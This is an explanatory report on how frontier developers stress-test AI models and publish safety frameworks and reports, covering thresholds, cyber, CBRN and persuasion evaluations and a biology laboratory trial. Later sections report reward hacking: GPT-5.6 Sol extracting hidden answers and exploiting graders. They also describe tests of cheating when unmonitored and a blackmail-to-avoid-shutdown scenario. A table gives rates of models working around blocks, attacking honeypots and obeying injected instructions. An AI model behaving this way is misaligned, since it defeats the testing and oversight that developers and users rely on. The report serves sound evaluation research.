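# How frontier AI developers stress-test their models and publish the findings

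## Who runs the tests and what they publish

Frontier developers, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. Before a developer releases a new model, its safety staff run stress tests to try to find out the worst the model can do. They test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and whether it could evade the people supervising it. They also test whether its safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access, hold up against a person determined to get around them. Developers set out in a safety framework which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. They publish some of the results in safety reports, a general name for documents whose titles vary widely.

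Developers began publishing documents about their models before they began stress-testing them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that developers attach to each model a short document stating what it is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI widened the idea to system cards, for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card covered weapons and cyber attacks as well as bias. Fortune (2025) traces Google's commitments on safety reporting to a meeting that the Biden administration convened in July 2023. That September, the British government asked Google DeepMind to describe its practice in seven areas of safety before the UK's AI Safety Summit, according to the company's reply (Google DeepMind, 2023). Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework the same month,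 and OpenAI followed in December. Google published its own on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

### The teams

At Google, this work is done mainly by the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the team the laboratory's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, and say it now focuses more on getting its work into production. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described the team as split between AGI Alignment, which researches how to keep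 advanced systems acting as their makers intend, for instance by studying a model's internal workings, and Frontier Safety, which develops and implements the company's framework.

Google DeepMind's job adverts show that its Frontier Safety work is divided between people who measure risk and people who build defences, all employed by the company that wants to launch the models. An advert for two engineers on the risk assessment team lists the duties as finding new routes to harm, designing ways to measure risk before and after safeguards, and forecasting risks that are not yet material. An advert for work on defences, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, gives the aim as "to de-risk model launches" and makes the engineer accountable for the safety and behaviour of the latest Gemini models.

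Other groups at Google handle more everyday harms. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the company's Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, in areas such as child safety. It also describes a Novel AI Testing team for new kinds of system, such as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

OpenAI's Preparedness team and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team do the equivalent work and, like Google's staff, follow a company rulebook. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into tiers by capability and sets the controls required at each tier before OpenAI develops a model further or deploys it, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's rulebook is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta has a policy under which it could hold back models it judges too risky, according to iTnews' *Google's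 revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. It also published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark. xAI assesses its models under a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

### Stress tests, benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, usually used to compare models under the same conditions. Testers looking for the worst case want something closer to an upper limit, so they put effort into elicitation, using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that assessments have to err on the side of caution because other people may work much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than Google does to assess it. Google therefore tries to test models with more computing time and with scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it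 plan, use tools and try again. A low score after serious elicitation is better evidence of safety than a low benchmark score, but it doesn't rule out that someone else could get more from the same model.

Some stress tests include benchmarks. OpenAI ran its model Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for writing code that exploits software flaws, and Rediff reports a perfect score on known vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities may appear in a model's training data, so such a score can reflect recall as well as skill. OpenAI also ran an internal evaluation designed to exclude such contamination, in which Astra found two previously unknown flaws in real software.

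In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Google describes it as unstructured testing meant to find risks that standard evaluations miss. It counts both red-teaming and large-scale evaluations that follow a set procedure as stress testing. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none, because the attackers may have missed some.

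An audit examines the company rather than the model. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised on the version it released, and whether it acted on the results. Google undertakes to do something similar internally by assessing its own adherence to the framework at least once a year and having its corporate governance bodies review the assessment. Outside testers are the government institutes, non-profits and firms that test a model independently of its developer, and their work is not an audit either. Google names the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research as outside testers for Gemini 3. They examined the model, which is a separate job from checking Google's compliance with its own rules.

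In all of these tests except the audit, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem called evaluation awareness.

### From a route to harm to a threshold

Well before anyone prompts a model, the test team identifies specific ways a model could cause severe harm, a step called threat modelling. For each one, the team then asks what minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. This minimum is the capability threshold, and the tests are meant to measure how close a model is to it.

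In a cyber attack, for example, the attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, get in, move through the network and do the damage. Suppose a criminal group with modest resources can already do everything except find new weaknesses. A model that finds them would let the group complete the attack, and it makes little difference whether the model can also write persuasive phishing emails. The test for that threshold is therefore to give the model software with undiscovered flaws and see what it finds. In March 2025, Google researchers published a method that covers every phase of an attack in this way.

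Setting the threshold at the minimum gives an early warning. It also makes the whole programme depend on the team foreseeing each route, since an unforeseen route gets no threshold and no test. Google says it keeps looking for further risk domains.

Most thresholds for misuse refer to uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help, such as the internet. In its misuse thresholds, Google compares the model with a world that has no generative AI, so a Gemini model can reach a threshold even if a rival's model already offers the same help. Google considers the rival's model later, when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

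Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest frontier model, follows the same order. Each chapter on misuse covers threat models, then an assessment against the threshold, then outside testing and a conclusion. The chapter on chemical and biological weapons has a separate heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Google's framework, version 3.1

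Google published the current version of its framework, which covers four risk domains, on 17 April 2026. Three concern misuse, where a person does harm with the model's help: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In this domain, Google worries that society could become less able to manage AI risks if AI research speeds up too much or models escape proper supervision.

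Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels below them, for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Domain | Threshold | A model reaches it when it... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift, Tracked | helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | None stated |
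| CBRN | Uplift level 1, Critical | helps the same kind of actor enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1, Critical | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1, Critical (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially shift beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | 2+ |
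| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and Situational Awareness, Tracked | knows enough about its own deployment, and evades basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None stated |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Acceleration level 1, Critical | has already sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Automation level 1, Critical | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |

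The last column concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who obtains them may be able to strip out the model's safeguards. Google takes its scale from the research organisation RAND, but added level 2+, which is RAND's second level with further measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google recommends only this level for cyber because it expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce the damage from a stolen model, and it doubts that stricter security would do enough good to justify the harm to innovation. It recommends level 4 for full automation of AI research, but insists that the whole field would have to adopt it.

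The two CBRN thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and the GovAI post criticizes Google, with reason, for never explaining where one ends and the other begins. The post also calls the stealth threshold vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would settle whether a model has reached it. The threshold's wording does put the burden of proof on Google, since a model counts as having reached it as soon as Google cannot rule the danger out. Google uses similar wording in its summary of the Argon results, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyber and for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth, which is weaker than a finding that Argon had reached them.

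The acceleration threshold is also odd because Google words it in the past tense, so a model reaches it only after the acceleration has happened. For both ML R&D levels, Google may also rely on information about its own progress, arguing that no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This is sensible, but no outsider could repeat the measurement.

Testing takes place at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between two rounds. Google therefore sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. Crossing one is a warning that the model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Tracked levels also sit below the critical levels, but they mark smaller harms that need their own response. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan, which usually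 means applying safeguards. It may instead move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

The risk process has five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, mitigation, residual risk assessment and a decision on whether to accept the risk. Inherent risk is the danger a model poses without safeguards, and residual risk is the danger that remains once they are in place. Google fully assesses inherent risk before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Its main tests are "early warning evaluations", each designed around a scenario from the threat modelling.

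Google checks later versions of a model less thoroughly. At the end of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, it compares checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with the last one it fully assessed, looking at features such as size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. It runs a new full assessment only if a version has material new abilities and Google believes they could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, so a product can improve for months without one. Google also treats checkpoints as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

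A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its risk in a given use is acceptably low. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of residual risk but no safety case. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether to accept the risk. Google does not say who sits on it, and the GovAI post lists this among the framework's main gaps, along with the lack of a firm commitment on when outside experts take part.

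The domains in Google's Frontier Safety Framework have changed between versions. An earlier version took an exploratory approach to misalignment. Its thresholds marked the point at which a model "starts to think deceptively", as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) put it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research ability. Version 3.1 merged misalignment into the research domain. Comparisons between Gemini reports therefore depend on which version of the framework Google applied in each.

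### The documents

| Document | What it contains | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risks, thresholds and promised responses; no test results | Apart from any launch; Google reviews its own at least yearly |
| Model card | A short account of a model's uses, limits and safety performance | Normally at release, with later updates |
| System card | Test results for a model together with its safeguards, often at length | Normally at release |
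| Framework report | Results against each threshold and the reasons for judging the model safe to deploy | Around the launch of a major model |
| Risk report | A judgement of the overall risk from a company's models | Periodically, not necessarily with a launch |
| Research paper | A test method or a finding, often tied to no single product | When the researchers finish the work |
| Incident report | What went wrong in a test or in use, and the remedy | After the event |

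The titles of these documents are a poor guide to their contents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself as a model card in its second paragraph, and Fortune uses the two terms interchangeably. Readers learn more from looking at what a document covers. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi suggests checking whether an outsider can get from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to some account of the remaining risk. A framework alone cannot pass this check because it contains no measurements, but it can specify what a company must later report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this in a chapter on the contents and updating of model reports.

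Google DeepMind directs readers to its model cards for summaries of safety results and to its longer framework reports for the full results. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published both the card and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025. Google has also published technical reports, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares to academic papers on a model's capabilities and benchmark performance. These reports can come out after people have started using a model. In May 2025, when people were already using the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company would publish one technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available.

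*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained Google's approach to safety on 13 October. By thezvi's count, the model card has 14 pages and the Safety & Security Report has 217, which makes the report much longer than the previous one. Besides giving results for each threshold, the report broadly assesses how far Google has automated its own AI research and the risk of losing control of its models. This brings it closer to a risk report, the kind of document that Anthropic has committed to publishing and that the GovAI post had recommended to Google in its comments on version 3.1.

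Research papers and incident reports are not tied to model launches. A paper may explain a test method long before any safety report includes a result from it, so readers often have to consult papers to learn how a test works. Incident reports describe events that may lead a developer to revisit its testing. Google, for example, says it may revise its residual risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards in light of incidents after release. Some information may go to governments and never reach the public. Google says it aims to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

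## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Test teams can't directly measure how much a model would help with a biological attack or an attack on a power grid, so they measure something safer and infer the danger from the result. They can give the model an exam, ask specialists to grade its advice, give it tools and a simulated network, or see what volunteers can do with it. These methods get closer to real harm, and slower, in roughly that order. Google used all four for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and described them in enough detail for a reader to follow most of its reasoning.

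### Question sets

Multiple-choice questions are the quickest test to run, because a computer can mark the answers. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on sets written by outside groups, including LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. The testers asked each question repeatedly because a model's answers vary between runs, and they shuffled the options because a model may favour one for its position in the list. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, most notably on questions about DNA cloning, but showed no significant change on the VCT.

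Google uses these scores mainly to rule out danger. The questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack, so a model that fails them probably can't help much, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The question sets were therefore most useful when models did badly, which they no longer do. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people who ran a large laboratory trial. The author argues that until recently companies could help rule out risks by pointing to models that scored worse than experts.

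Question sets can also be expensive to build. The same post puts the estimated cost of building the VCT at $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial with its 153 participants. A developer can rerun a finished set on every new model for very little money, but most sets become too easy for new models within months, and then somebody has to pay for a new one. The main advantage of question sets is speed. A company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned launch, which is enough time to run a question set but far too little for an experiment with people.

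### Answers that experts grade

For open-ended questions, the model writes out its advice and specialists judge it. Google varied the attacker's profile, resources, equipment and intended harm across questions. The specialists found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that a person with low or medium resources would need to act on them.

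In Google's red-teaming exercises for CBRN weapons, experts divide a scenario into stages and summarise what someone could find at each stage using only the internet. They then try to get the model to provide more than that, so the exercise estimates uplift. On biological, chemical and radiological weapons, Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by pulling public information together. Its nuclear answers were generally both accurate and usable, but they too contained little new information.

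Google judged that saved time alone would not add harm on a severe scale, arguing that the missing detail matters more than the hours saved. This fits awkwardly with its approach to cyber attacks, where it counts a cheaper attack as uplift.

An expert grader also has to imagine how a novice would use the model. The expert knows what to ask and notices wrong answers, so he may get more out of the model than a novice would. He may also dismiss an incomplete answer that a patient novice could have completed with twenty more questions, and in some of Google's conversations the follow-up questions were fixed in advance. The outside testers who examined Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological risks found that it could save time for technically trained people but was of minimal, and sometimes negative, value to the less trained.

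### Simulated tasks for agents

In an agent test, the model has to do a job rather than describe it. Google based its cyber tests on the cost of real attacks. Its staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, espionage by states, attacks on critical infrastructure and computer worms. They split each into seven phases:

- reconnaissance
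- weaponization, or preparing the malicious code
- delivery
- exploitation of a weakness
- installation
- command and control, meaning contact with the machines the attacker has taken over
- actions on objectives, such as stealing or destroying data

For each attack, one or two specialists estimated the cost of every phase and the share of it that AI could foreseeably automate.

To see how such estimates work, suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 for weaponization and $20,000 for delivery. Ignoring the cost of running the model, a model that automates half of the weaponization saves the attacker $200,000, or 20% of the total, while one that automates all of the delivery saves only 2%. The method therefore directs testers towards the expensive phases. However, it depends heavily on the guesses of one or two people per attack. Google also published no cost figures, so outsiders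 can't work out how much money a given test score would save an attacker.

Google then identified four key skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. Google and an outside partner built 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Twelve are hard, at the level of an experienced professional, and each tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. That put it over the alert threshold, the early warning mark below Google's critical level.

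Google had expected this set to become too easy for models and had commissioned a harder one from the same partner. The new challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the agent may have to scout the target, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. Google called the results preliminary and took them to confirm that the model was below the critical level.

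The two scores are compatible because the chances of success at each stage multiply. A model that gets through each of four stages half the time completes all four about 6% of the time. But a model that fails at the last stage also gets the same zero as one that fails at the first, and a human attacker working with the model could take over where it gets stuck. The 0 out of 13 is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence on uplift, which the threshold concerns.

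Google tested the ability to do AI research with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It left out two tasks that need internet access. On each remaining task, the agent had 32 hours, split into 16 attempts of 2 hours. Google made 24 runs per task, drew many random samples of 16 runs, and took the best score in each sample. The spread of those best scores gives the margin of error.

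This procedure, known as bootstrapping, shows how much a result depends on one lucky run. If runs can be drawn more than once, as is usual in bootstrapping, the best of the 24 runs appears in about 49% of the samples. Taking the best score makes sense when the agent can see its scores and keep its best work. In one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its scores, so Google used the average.

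Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on that task and on one called Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the others. Its overall score was substantially below the alert threshold. RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so Google uses it much as it uses the exams, taking low scores as a sign that a real acceleration of AI research is unlikely. A high score would show that the model can do these particular tasks but would leave open whether research as a whole had become faster.

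Google also ran agent tests of the abilities a model would need to escape supervision. In one, the model plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the top score, the model has to work out when it can cheat unnoticed. In another, a setting caps the model's output at a length too short for the task, and the model has to discover the cap and change the setting. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 challenges on stealth and 3 of 11 on situational awareness, meaning its grasp of its own circumstances. These tests don't measure whether a model tends to evade oversight.

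### What the number of attempts does to a score

Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a success rate of 2%, that chance is 18% with ten attempts and 98% with 200.

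By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence. After 200 failures, the limit is about 1.5%.

| Attempts per challenge | Gemini models that Google tested this way | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% | Highest true rate still possible after no success (95% confidence) |
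|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro (10 to 30 attempts) | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 2.5 Deep Think, on hard challenges | 64% | 5.8% |
| 75 | 3 Pro | 78% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 Pro | 87% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 2.5 Flash | 98% | 1.5% |

If Google also made 75 attempts at each of the 13 new challenges, Gemini 3 Pro's true success rate on any one of them could still have been nearly 4%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 25 attempts on average to succeed. That is more reassuring for a live network, where failed attempts may alert the defenders, than for a program that an attacker can copy and test repeatedly with little risk.

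More attempts give a better estimate of the success rate, but only for one set-up. Better tools or prompts can raise the rate itself, so elicitation also involves improving them. Google's software made the model review what it had just learned and check its strategy before each action, and let it retry up to five times when its output contained an error. The agent could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. Only for Gemini 3 Pro, Google added a custom search tool, a tool for reading long files and Python on Windows machines. It also let the model take more than the 40 steps allowed for earlier models.

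Google acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison between models, so some of the jump from 6 to 11 hard challenges solved may come from the tools. Google also lists larger attempt budgets among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages, although its own figures show 75 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was still right to give the newest model its best tools, because the older models were further from the threshold and finding out what the new model can do matters more than a consistent comparison.

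A faulty test can also produce a low score. Google used both manual review and Gemini to check samples of its transcripts for 12 kinds of failure, such as broken tools and error messages from the test environment. It also looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none.

### When a model cheats

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, but on two of them it used a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both because they decided that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. Excluding them would have lowered the score to 9 out of 12. Google had already recorded an alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so counting them probably did not change the verdict.

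The choice made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work.

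METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. When METR discarded them, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

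METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since the longest tasks in the test take a person about a day.

The more cautious way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Cheating should count as failure in a test of whether a model can do honest engineering work. But when the purpose is to rule out danger, counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, particularly since breaking into the marking system is itself a cyber skill. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

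METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

### Experiments with people

The most direct test of uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare the results. Google ran a similar test for harmful manipulation. It recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a given position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic.

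Google asked participants how strongly they held their view before and after they read flashcards or used a chatbot. It measured behaviour by whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition, and compared the groups with an odds ratio. For example, if 20% of flashcard readers and 30% of chatbot users signed a petition, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio would be about 1.7.

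Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. Google reported that the results were not close to its alert thresholds. The comparison with flashcards isolates what the conversation adds, because people also change their minds when they read arguments without AI.

Flashcards are a weak baseline, however, and a model that outperforms them may be no more persuasive than a competent human campaigner. Google's threshold also concerns large and systematic changes in high-stakes settings, and a research-platform volunteer signing a petition is a much smaller change with much lower stakes.

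In biology, studies done on a computer have given very different results from those done in a laboratory. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a computer-based study in which novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity tasks, some of them for up to 13 hours. Those with access to models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

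### The laboratory trial

The laboratory result comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce is one scientists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

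Participants got goals but no instructions. They had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the number of people who completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

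With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion, though the result is evidence against a very large one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

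The AI group did better on the finer measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just misses statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

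The logs and surveys help explain why strong exam results did not carry over to laboratory work. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells better by watching than by reading. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker would have longer to practise. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

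The trial by Hong and colleagues is almost certainly the one Google cites in its Gemini 3 Pro report. That report refers to preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had co-funded. Parry, Williams and colleagues confirm in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that Panoplia is Active Site's former name. Hong and colleagues also list the Forum among their funders and the Gemini 2.5 series among their models, and both their paper and Google's report describe a control group with internet access only.

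Google included the trial in its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not provide dangerous uplift, but gave no figures from it. The trial is only weak evidence for that claim because it had limited statistical power and, as Google acknowledged, participants used the previous generation of Gemini models.

Parry and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virology experts and forecasters with strong records to predict the trial's results before they were known. Respondents expected AI to raise the share of people who completed the sequence from 12% with the internet alone to 27%. According to a post on the trial's lessons published by METR, the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

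The author also notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, separate from any launch, to check whether testers are still interpreting the quicker tests' results correctly. This would work only where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Other studies would still have to address harder questions, such as whether AI helps a team of experts design something new.

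### Tests that the newest models have outgrown

Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for CBRN and failed every complete cyber attack. Eleven months later, Google could no longer rule out that its newest model was approaching the critical levels in both domains, according to the summary of the Argon report that thezvi quotes.

Several of the tests in this section no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, or leading models from each other. Only one of Google's 12 older hard cyber challenges was still unsolved in November 2025, and Google had already retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little information. The biology question sets provide much less reassurance now that models have overtaken the experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on known vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, so that measure can't show further improvement. A search for undiscovered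 flaws still can, because nobody knows how many exist.

A benchmark can also stop separating the leading models well before their scores reach 100%. On CWE-bench v1, which tests whether a model can repair security flaws, Argon, Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 all scored 68% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower, at 58% and 55%. The four leaders may share a real limit, or the remaining tasks may be faulty. The benchmark measures defence, so similar scores don't show that the four models are equally useful to an attacker.

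Google has begun to assess how AI has affected AI research in its own laboratory, as well as what an agent can do in 32 hours. In its Argon assessment, Google DeepMind reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. This evidence is closer to the wording of Google's acceleration threshold than any RE-Bench score is, but it requires more interpretation because a company has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without the model.

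Thezvi sees the same move towards overall judgement across the industry. Developers run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He has a point, because a company can be embarrassed by missing a fixed pass mark it set itself, and has much more room to explain away a bad result when it relies on overall judgement.

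## Testing for deception and for models that recognise a test

A capability test shows what a model can do when testers push it, but not how it will behave when a rule gets in the way of an ordinary task. Developers examine that behaviour in an alignment assessment, a group of tests for conduct such as misreporting work, cheating on tasks, exceeding instructions and weakening supervision. Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment appeared in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

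A single success is enough to prove that a model has an ability. Measuring a tendency means estimating how often the model does something, and the result depends on the situations that testers choose. If they strongly tempt a model to misbehave a thousand times, they learn that it can, but little about how often customers would see it misbehave.

Tests of how a model tends to behave mattered less while models were poor at evading supervision, as Gemini 3 Pro still was. Google is less sure that Argon is poor at this, and thezvi lists an alignment assessment among the new parts of the Argon report.

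### Scenarios with a temptation

In a staged scenario, testers give the model a legitimate task, make an improper shortcut available and count how often the model takes it. Early scenarios were dramatic, such as Anthropic's 2025 test of whether a model would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

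The scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are mostly closer to office work. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What counts as misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review | Retrying or getting around an action that a second model has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
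| Honeypot | Attacking a decoy system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions found on the board | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace applications | Causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |

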